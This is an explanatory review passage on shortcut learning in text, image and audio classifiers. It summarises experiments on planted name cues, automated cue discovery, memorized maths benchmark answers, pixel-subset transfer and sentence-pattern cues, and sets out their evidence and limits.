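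| Review | Name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive | Bad actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Positive | Good actor | 97.7 | 89.4 |
| Negative | Original | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative | Good actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |
| Negative | Bad actor | 88.7 | 74.8 |

The average harm from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. Since the model learned nothing new between the two measurements, it must already have been able to judge these reviews from their other words. This is unsurprising, because more than 99% of its training reviews contained neither name, so it could only learn to classify them from the rest of the text. The model still did worse on negative reviews with the good actor's name than on the originals, so the name also affected its predictions in some other way.

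### Which suspected cues does a classifier depend on?

Eshuijs and colleagues knew the shortcut because they had planted it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, present an automated way to find unknown ones and check whether a model depends on them:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
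2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A screening step checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.

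For example, "The committee did not approve the plan" could become "The committee rejected the plan", which contradicts the same premises without using "not". The measure is the change in the classifier's probability for the suspect label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern passes if the average change is below −0.03 and statistically significant. For MultiNLI, the language model generated 625 patterns, and the researchers ran the causal test on the best ten.

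| Dataset | Classifier | Cues tested | Cues that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| CivilComments | BERT and RoBERTa | 10 | 10 for each |
| SST-2 | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| IMDB | BERT | 8 | 0 |

Word overlap had the largest effect on MultiNLI, where removing one form of it lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average. Some of these estimates may be too high, because an edit often removed several patterns at once. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time on CivilComments, nine of the ten passed for BERT. People who checked 100 of the edited texts found that 94 had kept the correct label.

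A model may use a cue even when the test for that cue fails. The pattern most strongly associated with a label in MultiNLI was "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, and it failed the test for both models. But the reported average change was −7.4 points, close to the −7.9 for negation words, which passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

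The zeros for sentiment show that BERT doesn't rely on words like "excellent" beyond the sentiment they express, which is what a good classifier should do. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the zeros as correlations that the models have learned to ignore, but a classifier that depends heavily on "excellent" could also score zero. An edit that removes the word and keeps the review positive has to express approval in some other way, and the classifier may respond just as strongly to the replacement.

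### Memorized answers

A memorized answer works on only one question, whereas a rule such as "overlapping words mean entailment" also works on new examples of the same kind. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study memorization as a shortcut in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics. Earlier researchers had found that the model improved on public benchmarks after reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The test questions were probably in its pretraining data, so reinforcement learning may have taught it to retrieve the memorized answers.

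Yan and colleagues selected questions that the model answered incorrectly before this training but correctly afterwards, and compared them with questions it seemed to solve by reasoning. A linear probe separated the two groups best at layer 20. They then restored parts of layers 18 to 20, or of layers 21 and 22, to their state before the reinforcement learning.

| Selected questions from | Before training | After training | Layers 18–20 restored | Layers 21–22 restored |
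|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78% | 98% | 86% | 92% |
| MinervaMath | 50% | 88% | 72% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy on LiveMathBench, which the researchers treat as free of leaked questions, stayed at 70% throughout. This is good evidence that these layers help retrieve answers, but not that they store all of them. The "before" figures are puzzling because the researchers chose questions that the model had originally got wrong. Many were probably questions that it gets right only some of the time, and some of the gain may be chance.

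In a more selective test, they used a probe at layer 19 to flag suspicious questions and weakened 50 neurons only for those. The probe flagged 79 of 128 selected MATH-500 questions and none of 100 from LiveMathBench. The model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. Those 19 depended on the weakened neurons, but the other 109 could have come from reasoning or from memory by another route. In this case, the model had stored the answer itself and rarely used it, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could have worked out the solution from the question.

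### Where the features fell short

There is strong evidence that the networks in the Waterbirds, CelebA and planted-name experiments already contained the neglected information, because each did much better once the shortcut lost its influence. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case where the information was largely missing. They used images with a digit at the top and a car or truck at the bottom. When the digit always matched the label in training, the new linear classifier could no longer identify the vehicle well, but it came close to doing so when 1% of the training images were exceptions. Similarly, the XOR theorem shows that a network hardly learns the harder rule if exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough.

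Object shape in ImageNet is an intermediate case. When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 follows the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The ordinary network's features contained some information about shape, though apparently much less than the network could have learned.

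In the example of the judge and the lawyer, it is still unclear whether the information is missing from the model or present and unused. Last-layer retraining improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the shortcut in that test was negation, not word overlap. When Ravuru and Srivastava balanced their data for overlap as well, retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's MultiNLI score by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust. On CivilComments, the same method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. A method that retrained all of BERT's layers on MultiNLI raised its HANS accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, so some of the information the task requires may have been missing from the original features.

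One other possible explanation is that Ravuru and Srivastava took their balanced examples from the training set, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out examples work considerably better. Another is that BERT's last layer reads a single summary vector for each pair of sentences, while the vectors of the individual words may still record who called whom. Probing those word vectors for the subject and object of each verb would show whether they contain this information. If they do, swapping subject and object inside the network without changing the input words would show whether BERT's answer depends on that information.

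## Are the shortcuts general across models, datasets and tasks?

BERT's mistake about the judge and the lawyer could be a quirk of one trained network, a result of training on MultiNLI, or a general tendency of networks that learn from examples. Researchers can test the first explanation by giving the same fragment to another model trained on the same data, and the second by checking whether the cue still works on another dataset for the same task. If the cause is the way networks learn, similar behaviour should appear in very different tasks.

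BERT's reliance on word overlap is unlikely to be a quirk of that model, because all four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MultiNLI relied on it. The evidence for generality is more mixed for the short input fragments that preserve a model's answer.

### The same fragment in a second network

Feng and colleagues used the BiMPM model to shorten SNLI hypotheses, usually to one or two words. They gave 150 of these fragments, 50 from each class, to a model with a different design, the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction as BiMPM 81.3% of the time.

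Carter and colleagues got a very different result with images. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 test images from only the 5% of each image's pixels that were selected using that model. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its training run, classified 25.8% correctly from the same pixels.

| | Shortened SNLI hypotheses | 5% of an image's pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Network used to select the fragments | BiMPM | ResNet18 |
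| Result in other networks | Same label for 81.3% | Correct class for 25.8% (ResNet18), 27.5% (VGG16) and 29.2% (ResNet20) |
| Chance | 33.3% | 10% |
| Share of the distance from chance to 100% | 72% | 18 to 21% |

One measure counts matching labels and the other counts correct ones, but this matters little here because the first ResNet18 was nearly always correct. Even with only 150 fragments, the SNLI figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between the two results.

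Correlations between words and labels probably explain much of the transfer in SNLI. Any model trained on that dataset can learn that "sleeping" usually appears in contradictions, so a hypothesis reduced to "sleeping" should affect many models similarly. The second model also received the full, unreduced premise, which may have contributed to the agreement. If a hypothesis-only classifier gave the same labels to about 80% of the fragments, the statistics of individual words would be enough to explain the result.

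The pixel search had far more candidates to choose from. A hypothesis of eight words contains only 36 fragments of one or two words, whereas there are about 2²⁸⁸ possible selections of pixels. With so many, a search can easily find one that a particular network responds to by accident. The masked images were also much less like the networks' training data.

Still, the other networks did better on the selected pixels than on random ones, where all three designs scored about 10%, so some of the signal carries over. Sharing a design didn't help, since the second ResNet18 did no better than VGG16 or ResNet20. Most of what made a fragment sufficient seems to have depended on the particular training run.

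### Learning from another network's pixels

New networks can still learn to classify these fragments, even when a network of a different design selected them. Carter and colleagues tested all six combinations of three designs, training and testing each new network on only the selected pixels.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on them (%) | New network | New network's accuracy on the fragments (%) | Same design trained and tested on whole images (%) |
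|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | ResNet18 | 92.53 | 95.17 |
| ResNet20 | 92.48 | VGG16 | 92.47 | 93.69 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | ResNet20 | 94.88 | 92.52 |
| ResNet18 | 94.76 | VGG16 | 94.88 | 93.69 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | ResNet20 | 92.05 | 92.52 |
| VGG16 | 93.27 | ResNet18 | 92.57 | 95.17 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain valid signals that don't depend on the architecture. This is compatible with the poor transfer between trained networks, because a network can learn a pattern from examples even if it would not have responded to that pattern before training on them.

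But the table also suggests that the choice of pixels supplied part of the signal. ResNet20 was more accurate on 5% of the pixels than on whole images, as long as ResNet18 had chosen them. Those pixels can't contain more of the photograph's information than the whole photograph does, so the choice must have passed on some of what ResNet18 had extracted from the full image. In the first four rows, the new network's accuracy is within 0.12 points of the selecting network's. We would expect this if the new network had learned to recover the selecting network's prediction, perhaps partly from the positions of the pixels, which is the kind of leakage that Rong and colleagues describe.

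The new networks also learned a different function from the ordinary ones. When Carter and colleagues tested them on whole images, ResNet18 scored only 20.9% and VGG16 41.6%. Low scores are unsurprising, because whole images are out-of-distribution for a network that has seen only fragments. But they mean that success on the fragments is poor evidence about what an ordinary network uses in a whole image.

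Choosing pixels at random avoids the problem of leakage. On ImageNet, new Inception v3 networks classified 64.5% of images correctly from a random tenth of the pixels, compared with 71.4% from a selected tenth. Much of the information in a photograph is therefore redundant, and a network that can classify images without most of their pixels hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut.

### Ensembles and input dropout

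If a subset of the input is sufficient for only one network, it should no longer be sufficient when several networks must agree. Carter and colleagues tested this with ensembles, which average the class scores of separately trained networks. The sufficient subsets for an ensemble were larger than those for its members, and the ensemble was more accurate.

They also tried input dropout, which sets each pixel to zero with probability 0.2 during both training and testing. This also made the subsets larger. The table shows how both methods affected ResNet18's accuracy. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and other corruptions, and CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs that other researchers collected in a similar way to the originals.

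| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.17 | 75.08 | 88.89 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.07 | 77.00 | 90.30 |
| Input dropout | 94.15 | 80.35 | 86.28 |

The ensemble did better on all three test sets. Input dropout helped more with corrupted images, raising accuracy by 5.3 to 6.3 points across the three designs, but it lowered accuracy on the new photographs by 2.1 to 5.2 points. Carter and colleagues suggest that randomly dropping pixels disrupts spurious signals. If that were the main effect, we might expect better accuracy on the new photographs too. The network may instead have learned to classify images with damaged pixels, which are common in CIFAR-10-C and rare in ordinary photographs.

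Larger subsets are also an uncertain sign of improvement. People recognize more images when they see more pixels (40.0% of images at 30% of the pixels and 68.2% at half), but a subset can also grow because the network has become less confident. When Carter and colleagues applied temperature scaling to ResNet18, the average subset at 99% confidence grew from 2.53% to 3.54% of the image, although the network still ranked the classes in the same order. An ensemble whose members disagree about a fragment will also be less confident, which may explain some of the growth in its subsets.

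### Words that matter in one kind of review

For datasets, the test is whether a cue keeps its value when the task stays the same and the source of the texts changes. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, use this idea to find shortcut words automatically. They applied it to BERT models that classify the sentiment of reviews, in three steps:

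1. Score every word by how much attention the classifier pays to it, weighted by the predicted probability of the label. If Iₜ is the normalized score of word t and cₜ is its number of occurrences, the final score is log Iₜ − λ/log(1 + cₜ). The second term, whose strength λ sets, lowers the rank of rare words.
2. Run the same model on a second dataset and look for words whose scores are much lower there. "Great" should matter in any review, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.
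3. Replace each remaining word with similar words and measure the change in accuracy. This should remove words such as "delicious", which are informative but belong to one subject.

In one negative review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction to positive. In a positive review of a remote control, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" changed the prediction to negative.

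Three crowd workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences containing it. The table shows the share of the 50 highest-ranked words that they judged to be shortcuts.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon Kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The confirmed shortcuts were closely tied to each dataset's subject. They included "burgers", "patio" and "bartenders" in the Yelp reviews, and brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" in the kitchen reviews.

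But the method can't show that most shortcuts are specific to a dataset, because its second step looks only for dataset-specific words. A misleading cue that worked equally well in both datasets would pass as genuine. Cues can carry over when datasets are produced in similar ways. Negation, for instance, marked contradictions in both SNLI and MultiNLI, as Gururangan and colleagues found, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in much the same way.

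Wang and colleagues also masked the confirmed shortcuts, retrained the models and tested them on other kinds of reviews. Accuracy rose most, from 71.45% to 72.82%, for a model trained on kitchen reviews and tested on film reviews. In the other five combinations, the change ranged from −0.17 to +1.03 percentage points. The masked words were probably real shortcuts, but they account for little of the difficulty of moving from kitchen reviews to film reviews. The rest may come from cues that involve several words, or from expressions that film reviewers use and kitchen reviewers rarely do.

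### Swapping the premise

A model trained on complete examples may not rely on the cues that a hypothesis-only classifier finds. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) measure this reliance directly across ten datasets and four tasks in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned 12 language models, a larger and a smaller version from each of six families. They also tested two more models on questions about images.

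Their method replaces one part of an example with the same part of another, chosen at random. For instance, they pair the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" with the premise "The dog barked". The sentences are unrelated, so the correct label is now "neutral". If x₁ is the original premise, x₁′ the new one, x₂ the hypothesis and f the model's prediction, then

attentiveness = share of examples for which f(x₁′, x₂) ≠ f(x₁, x₂)

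The researchers count only examples that the model did not originally label "neutral", and try five replacement premises for each. Unlike a missing premise, a mismatched one leaves the input in its usual form. They checked 50 new pairs per dataset by hand, and the expected change of label was right for 92 to 100% of them in the datasets they kept. They left out SNLI because the expected change was right for only 70% of its pairs. Two captions about people often contradict each other if a reader assumes that they describe the same person.

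The table gives attentiveness for five of the models, each in its larger version. RTE is a small inference dataset with two labels, PAWS contains sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, and SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD.

| Model | RTE | MultiNLI | PAWS | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 | 98.0 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0 | 69.8 | 78.7 | 98.2 |
| DeBERTa | 100.0 | 68.6 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
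| T5 | 100.0 | 71.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The same designs almost always used the premise on RTE but often kept their answer without it on MultiNLI. This suggests that the dataset is the main cause, and a further experiment supports that. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the MultiNLI training data, T5's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

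But models didn't always rely on a cue that was in the data. On SQuAD 2.0, models that saw only part of the input scored as high as 98.5%, though this may partly reflect how the researchers measured it. Yet models trained on the full input nearly always changed their answer when the paragraph changed. On MultiNLI, models that saw only the hypothesis reached 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label, and models trained on the full input did rely on the hypothesis.

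The labels may explain part of the difference between RTE and MultiNLI. On RTE, the test counts only predictions of "entailment", which a model is unlikely to keep when the two sentences share few words. MultiNLI also has contradictions, and a word like "nobody" can suggest that label whatever the premise. A model can therefore be highly attentive and still use another shortcut. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that relies on word overlap could get a nearly perfect attentiveness score and still fail on HANS.

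On MultiNLI, the larger model was less attentive than the smaller one in five of the six families. Examples in the prompt could also reduce attentiveness. The attentiveness of a 2022 version of GPT-3 on MultiNLI fell from 92.9% without examples to 62.0% with nine, even though its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorized the benchmark. Another possibility is that it tended to answer "neutral" without examples, which raises the score on this measure. Flan-T5-XL, however, stayed at about 99% with three examples.

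### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Newer language models learn from many tasks at once, so a cue may indicate which task or subject a prompt belongs to. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies one such cue, a sentence's sequence of parts of speech (for example, adverb, verb, proper noun, verb). In its opening example, a model that correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but no meaning.

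To control the cue, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. For example, a sentence linking a place to a country might say that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, and tested each fact with its usual pattern and with one from another subject area. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. The questions about Paris illustrate the changes but were not used in training.

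| Change to the wording | Illustration | Correct with usual pattern | Correct with another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

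In the first three rows, the wrong pattern lowered accuracy by 37 to 54 points across all three model sizes, and larger models were no less affected. With the usual pattern, antonyms changed accuracy very little, so the models made little use of what those words meant.

However, the experiment's design makes this shortcut unusually useful. The sentences state only a vague association, so apart from the names, the pattern is the best clue to whether the answer should be a country, an award or a musical genre. The experiment shows that language models can learn to link a pattern to a type of answer, but it doesn't test whether they would rely on the pattern over a sentence that states the relation clearly.

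The row with random words also fits the explanation poorly. These sentences keep exactly the same parts of speech, yet accuracy falls to 13%. If the part-of-speech pattern alone had triggered the answer, accuracy should have stayed high, as it did for "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The cue probably includes familiar phrasing as well as grammar.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions. In a sentiment task with words replaced by synonyms, switching to patterns they classed as belonging to another area lowered accuracy from 85% to 48% for OLMo-2-7B and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o, but Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%.

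These drops are weaker evidence than the ones in the controlled experiment. The researchers didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which facts, so they classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as foreign if it didn't. Because of this grouping, a slightly reworded prompt will usually do better in the familiar group, whatever made the model sensitive to the original wording. The researchers also say they can't confirm whether GPT-4o or Llama-4 trained on FlanV2, and they tested no reasoning models. So the results don't establish how far current models depend on sentence patterns.

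### Habits that recur with different cues

The cues in these experiments have different origins. The selected pixels are mostly specific to a single trained network, since even another network of the same design rarely recognizes them. "Sleeping", "Cuisinart" and the overlap between a premise and its hypothesis come from datasets, and models of several designs learn them from the same examples. The link between syntax and subject in OLMo-2 also came from its training data, although similar links could form wherever one kind of task has its own standard phrasing.

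The tendency to learn an easy cue before a harder one is much more widespread. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour rapidly at first, and that the digit became dominant only later. Sound classifiers can develop shortcuts too. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which a particular background accompanied the target sound. They counted a shortcut as learned only for the four pairings where removing the background significantly lowered performance, including birds with wind and cars with male speech. A background that accompanies the target therefore doesn't always become a shortcut.

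Models with different designs can also be confident about meaningless fragments. Feng's team found this in text models and in models that answer questions about images, and Carter's team found similar fragments for an adversarially trained network and a vision transformer. Different networks can therefore share this weakness even when different fragments expose it.

Even if different models learn shortcuts in the same way, the same fix may not work for all of them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer of a vision model was responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers mostly helped encode the misleading feature, while later ones mostly lost the intended feature. Where the encoding happened depended heavily on the dataset and architecture, so freezing or retraining the same layers in every model is unlikely to work.
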